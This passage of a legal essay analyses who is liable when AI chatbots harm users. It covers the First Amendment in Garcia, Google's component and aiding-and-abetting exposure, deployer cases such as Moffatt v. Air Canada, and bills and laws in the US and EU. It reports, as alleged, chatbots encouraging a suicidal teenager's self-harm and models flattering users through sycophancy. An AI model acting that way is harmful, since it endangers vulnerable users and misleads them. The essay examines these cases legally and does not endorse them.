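If the output is speech, decades of case law favor the defendants. Their motion cited suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reports. The plaintiffs lost both suits. In the Osbourne case, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court applied the incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under that test, the government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause it imminently and is likely to succeed. The song, recorded years before the listener's death, did not meet that test.

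FIRE cites similar decisions about television. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a Florida federal court refused to impose a duty of care on broadcasters after a boy allegedly became addicted to television violence and imitated it.

A negligence claim could hardly survive the incitement test, because incitement requires intent to cause harm and negligence does not. Garcia would have struggled to show that anyone at the company intended her son's death. If Conway had treated the output as fully protected and applied this test, the claims based on what the Characters said about suicide would almost certainly have failed. Barthold argues more broadly that a duty of care is a "duty to censor" when the product is speech.

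The older cases differ from *Garcia*, however, because Osbourne recorded one song for the whole public and could not know who was listening, while a chatbot's reply goes to one person and depends on what that person has just typed. Courts have sometimes allowed liability for words in settings closer to a chatbot conversation. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a young woman's First Amendment defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against a radio station whose contest had led two teenagers to race each other and force another driver off the road.

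Both decisions show that speech can lead to liability without meeting the incitement test. Neither creates a general duty to talk carefully, since Carter knew that her boyfriend was suicidal and the radio station had offered prizes to whoever reached its disc jockey first. Defamation can also lead to liability without incitement, and under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person can win a defamation case by proving negligence. FIRE argues that if chatbot output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone, so the defamation suits against AI developers would make no sense. But a court could call the output speech and still have to decide whether a particular claim may proceed. Even Barthold allows that a plaintiff might overcome the First Amendment by showing that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, though he would set a high standard.

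A related problem is whether AI companies should be liable when a chatbot gets facts wrong. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) begins with two people who went foraging in 1988, ate mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had identified as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, but in *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) a federal appeals court ruled that it had no duty to check the book's accuracy. AI companies can fairly ask why they should have a greater duty to be accurate in a casual conversation. But the publisher had neither written nor edited the encyclopaedia, and a chatbot developer cannot point to an outside author in the same way.

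Bambauer also opposes a general duty. In *Negligent AI Speech*, she observes that people have always given one another bad advice on a very large scale. She called Sewell's death a tragedy but did not think it justified making the industry "keep all people safe from their own expressive explorations" (quoted in *Reason*). This is partly an argument about what tort law should demand, so a judge could accept it without deciding the constitutional question.

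### Claims confined to design

Bambauer thinks Conway was wrong to doubt that the output is speech, but she accepts Conway's limit on the product claims. Bambauer wrote that confining them to defects in the app "seems correct", because it avoids the First Amendment defence that media companies usually raise.

Garcia also described her case as one about design, but she defined design more broadly. In a filing quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she said the issue was not just the messages but that the defendants had designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would send them. Under this theory, a jury would still have to find the messages harmful, so the speech problem would remain.

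In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a suit over allegedly addictive video games, a federal judge in Illinois rejected the plaintiffs' design argument, which was that the companies could have fixed the defective features without changing any content. The judge compared this to ordering authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers and claiming that the order left their books alone. FIRE relies on the decision, which came out a month before Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia*.

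The comparison fits features that shape a conversation. Barthold told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that how readily a model disagrees with its user is an expressive decision by the developer. If he is right, the ChatGPT plaintiffs who complain of sycophancy will face a First Amendment defence even if they call it a design defect, because fixing it would require OpenAI to change the content of the model's responses.

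The free-speech defense is weak against a claim that the app should have had a reporting tool, because such a tool doesn't change the chatbot's replies. An age check doesn't change them either, but it can keep some people from reading them. California's law in *Brown* only restricted sales to minors, and the Supreme Court still struck it down. The Court's more recent approval of age checks for pornography sites helps plaintiffs most when their complaint is about sexual content.

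*Angelilli* is also less useful to chatbot companies than FIRE suggests. The judge applied the First Amendment because the games' algorithms "generated words and images its human creators intended". Character Technologies could not easily claim that it intended a reply nobody had foreseen. If it had made that claim, Garcia could have used it against the company at trial.

### Section 230

Section 230, a federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have read it as a broad immunity that has protected internet companies from many lawsuits over their users' posts. Conway's order records no Section 230 defence from any defendant, and she did not rule on one.

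The defence would have been difficult to make, because the company's own model generated the replies. The company might have had a slightly better argument for characters created by users, who supply the name and description, though Garcia alleged that the output still came mostly from the company's programming. A company that calls its output third-party content would also find it harder to claim that output as its own editorial expression.

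A Munich court considered a similar question about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers. The summaries had linked the publishers to scams, but none of the sources Google cited made that connection. The ruling has no force in the United States, but an American plaintiff could make the same factual argument against a Section 230 defence.

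## Who is liable: the developer, the app company or the deployer

Character Technologies both trained its model and ran the app, so Garcia did not have to choose between blaming the developer and blaming the app company. The case against Google was harder to make. Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and had only invested in Character Technologies and sold it a service. Garcia argued that Google was liable because it had supplied a component of the app and had knowingly helped Character Technologies do harm. Judge Conway let both theories go forward. These rulings matter most to other companies that supply AI models.

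### What Google allegedly contributed

Garcia's account starts with LaMDA, the model that Google had refused to release. According to the complaint, as summarized by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Google still encouraged Shazeer and De Freitas to stay and keep developing the technology. They allegedly began work on their start-up before they left. Garcia also alleged "on information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand, that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google".

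In May 2023 Character Technologies became a Google Cloud customer, which gave it the specialised chips that ran its model. Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google took a $2.7 billion non-exclusive licence, and as part of the deal it hired several key employees and gave up the note.

The dates weaken Garcia's case somewhat. The companies announced the licence just over five months after Sewell died, so it cannot have contributed to his death, although it might help to show how close the companies were. The cloud contract is more relevant. Garcia alleged that without Google's chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". But the app had been open to the public for months before May 2023, and Sewell had started using it in April, so a jury would have wanted to know what it ran on until May.

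### The component part ruling

Conway took Florida's two tests for the liability of a component part manufacturer from *Scheman-Gonzalez v. Saber Manufacturing* (2002). Under the first, the manufacturer is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. Under the second, the part itself need not be defective. The manufacturer is liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

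Conway first rejected one version of Garcia's theory, that Google had supplied a component just because Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made publicly available. She relied on *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which a Florida federal court held that drug companies had not supplied a component to a generic manufacturer just because the manufacturer chose to use an identical label.

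But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Considering this together with the cloud contract, Conway concluded that Google's alleged involvement was enough to meet the second test. She contrasted the case with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), where the court held that a company's work with Saturn on designing car seats did not alone amount to substantial participation in integrating the seats into the cars.

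The cloud contract only weakly supports this conclusion. Chips run whatever model the customer loads onto them, and renting them out does not show that Google helped decide how the Characters would talk. The defect Conway identified was the model's human manner, which would have been the same on another company's chips. The seat maker in *Bearint* arguably had more say over the finished car than a cloud provider has over an app. The allegation about Google's own technology is much stronger, but Garcia would have had to prove that Character Technologies used something Google had supplied, not just what its founders had learned at Google.

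### Aiding and abetting

To claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, Garcia had to allege an underlying wrong, Google's actual knowledge of it, and substantial assistance. Alleging that Google should have known is not enough.

Conway found the allegation of knowledge plausible because Google's internal reports had described dangers in LaMDA. She compared it to *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), in which a bank's own investigator had found unusual activity in a fraudster's accounts. The comparison is generous to Garcia because Google's researchers had studied Google's own models, and Google could have known that LaMDA was risky in 2021 without knowing that Character.AI was defective two years later. Eric Goldman's blog points out that Google may have thought one of the companies had dealt with the problem by then.

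Google also argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, because strict liability does not require knowledge. Conway answered in a footnote that the maker's knowledge may be irrelevant to the claim against the maker, but a plaintiff can still prove that the helper knew.

On assistance, Google relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the group had used services open to everyone and the recommendation algorithms handled its posts like any others. Conway distinguished Google's cloud services because they were available only to "highly sophisticated parties" and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

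This difference is real but small, since cloud companies presumably tailor their services to many large customers. The assistance requirement alone would cover a great deal of ordinary business. The knowledge requirement limits the ruling more, because a cloud company that rents out chips without knowing of a particular danger is not liable for aiding and abetting, however closely it works with the customer.

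### The founders

Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the Constitution's due process clause gave the court jurisdiction in the usual way. She argued instead that Character Technologies was their "alter ego". To prove this, she had to show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury.

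Garcia alleged that the founders had personally coded much of the model, had formed the company to get around Google's safety rules, and had then returned to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company". Conway thought these allegations "conceivably could support" the theory. She denied the founders' motions but allowed them to renew them after 90 days, and let Garcia gather evidence about jurisdiction.

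Conway postponed the question of whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders, and the case settled without any reported answer. Some summaries nevertheless describe this as a victory for Garcia. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026), for example, lists a ruling that jurisdiction was appropriate. Garcia would probably have struggled to prove that Character Technologies had no existence apart from its founders, because the company had raised $193 million in one funding round.

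### Companies that supply models for other companies' apps

Goldman's larger worry is that any company that lets others build its LLM into their apps could be strictly liable for the harm those apps cause. He argues that developers would then keep their models for their own products, and a few large companies would control even more of the market. He put the point as a question and said he was not an expert in product liability. The lawyer Lena Kempe similarly warns in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) that the ruling could bring the whole AI supply chain into court, including cloud and hardware providers.

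Conway's order does not go that far. Her point about similar, publicly available technology protects a company whose ideas others have merely copied, and both component tests require more than a place in the supply chain. But Goldman's fear is reasonable about the first test, because a developer can meet it without knowing anything about the app if the model was defective when the developer supplied it.

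Suppose a companion app encourages a suicidal teenager and the court follows Conway. The app company bought access to a general model that the developer offers to any business on standard terms. Selling access on those terms is not substantial participation in the app's design, so the developer is not liable under the second test. Under the first test, a jury could find the model itself defective if it tends to encourage suicidal users in every app. If it does so only because the app company instructed it never to break character, the fault is in the app. A sensible developer would therefore test how its model treats distressed users under such instructions, and keep the results.

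If the developer's engineers helped tune the model for the app and trained it to sound like a devoted partner, the second test fits well, because they helped create the feature that allegedly caused the harm. *Bearint* would still protect a developer whose engineers only adapted the model to run faster. Working closely with the app company also makes the developer more likely to learn of a danger. If its engineers continued their work after seeing the chatbot encourage self-harm in test conversations, a plaintiff would have a stronger aiding-and-abetting claim than Garcia had.

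A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, may never learn that the app exists. It has not participated in the app's design or knowingly assisted anyone. Its position under the first test is less certain than Conway's remark about public technology suggests, because downloaded weights, unlike a published method, are a working part of the finished app. The developer could reply that it sold nothing and that the app company removed its safeguards. The second reply would often be true, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model. Of the three developers, this one is the most likely to avoid liability, although Conway did not consider published weights.

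### Businesses that deploy a finished chatbot

*Garcia* does not settle the liability of a shop, bank or school that buys a finished chatbot and offers it to the public, because no such deployer was in the case. Conway's negligence reasoning might still apply, since she based the duty of care on creating a foreseeable risk that the defendant was in a position to control. A deployer can usually decide who may use the chatbot and when to switch it off, but it cannot retrain the model.

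Under product liability, a plaintiff would often pursue the company that designed the chatbot rather than the deployer. A court could instead treat the chatbot like an employee. Employers are generally liable for the carelessness of employees doing their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A business would then be liable for a careless reply from its chatbot as if a member of staff had written it. The plaintiff would not have to separate design from content, since an employer is responsible for what its staff tell customers. A chatbot is not a person and cannot be negligent in law, so the court would have to ask whether the reply would have been negligent if a human employee had given it.

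*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is often cited for the idea that a company is liable for what its chatbot tells customers. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the site, they could not claim it after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

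Air Canada had suggested that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal found this remarkable, since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, not as an employee, and said that the airline was responsible for everything on the site and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This is ordinary negligence by the deployer, and the tribunal did not need to ask who had built the software. The decision does not bind American courts, and a wrong answer about a refund is much easier to judge than months of conversation with a lonely teenager.

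The suit over Gemini on school laptops involves a deployer with much less control. The parents of a girl the complaint calls Emma filed it on 2 November 2026. According to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but the AI features in Google's search engine remained available. Google says this "AI Mode" has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get around them. The family's lawyer told the news agency AFP that schools should turn search off until Google removes AI Mode or makes it safe.

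Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports that the complaint names Google and Alphabet. The claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence, according to the family's lawyers in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). The lawyers also allege that Google withholds chat records from schools and parents when a child uses a student account, although ordinary account holders can see their own. If that is true, it would be unfair to treat Gemini as the school's employee, because the school had not chosen this chatbot to speak for it, had tried to keep chatbots out, and could not read the conversations.

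Google might still blame the school. According to the lawyers' own account, the school's monitoring software was misconfigured and sent its alerts to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier, but who still alerted the parents in time for Emma's father to intervene. A court may therefore have to consider the school's share of the fault, even though nobody has sued the school.

### How legislators divide responsibility

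The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, would answer many of these questions. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Liability would be strict in the last case. The bill's definition of design includes the choice of training data and the system's unexpected behaviours, so a developer could not easily argue that a harmful tendency was never part of the design.

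The definition of a developer covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or owns an AI system. An app company that builds its own chatbot on another company's model would probably qualify, as would the model's maker. A business that deploys the finished chatbot is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss an otherwise blameless deployer that asks to leave the case.

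If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, however, the court may hold the deployer liable in its place. A school that had licensed a chatbot from an insolvent developer could end up paying for defects it had no power to fix, and its right to recover the money from the developer would be worth little. The rule protects injured people at the expense of deployers, who would have good reason to check a supplier's finances and insurance before signing a contract.

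Under the bill, a developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's "substantial modification", but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to modify will find it hard to argue that it did not anticipate a deployer's changes.

Kempe advises AI companies to require clients, by contract, to pay for lawsuits over the clients' own modifications or high-risk uses. The bill would void contract terms that "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability, so these clauses might be enforceable only where the client was at fault.

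The bill has not become law. PolicyRisk's *S2937*, which tracks it, lists two further cosponsors from March 2026 and no recorded vote. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced another bill, which would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.

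California has already passed a narrower law, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers deployers as well as developers, and would rule out an argument like the one the tribunal attributed to Air Canada.

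AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable or determine whether a chatbot is a product. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, which codifies the rule, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the rule applies to Emma's case, Google could still blame the school but not Gemini. A developer can also argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular reply, which is often a better argument than blaming the AI.

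The parties in *Garcia* disputed whether a chatbot app is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly defines products to include software. The directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It imposes liability without fault and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. Under the directive's preamble, however, information is not a product, so European courts may have to distinguish, as Conway did, between an app and the ideas expressed in it.

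The manufacturer of the finished product is liable under the directive. So is the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective, if the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. A developer that sells access to its model could therefore be liable alongside the app company. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which helps a volunteer who publishes a model more than a company that publishes one commercially. A deployer that only uses a chatbot is not its manufacturer, but a business can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a chatbot outside the original manufacturer's control.

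The directive applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December. Chatbots released earlier remain under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products. Companies often replace the model behind a chatbot while keeping its name, so courts will have to decide which replacements are substantial enough.
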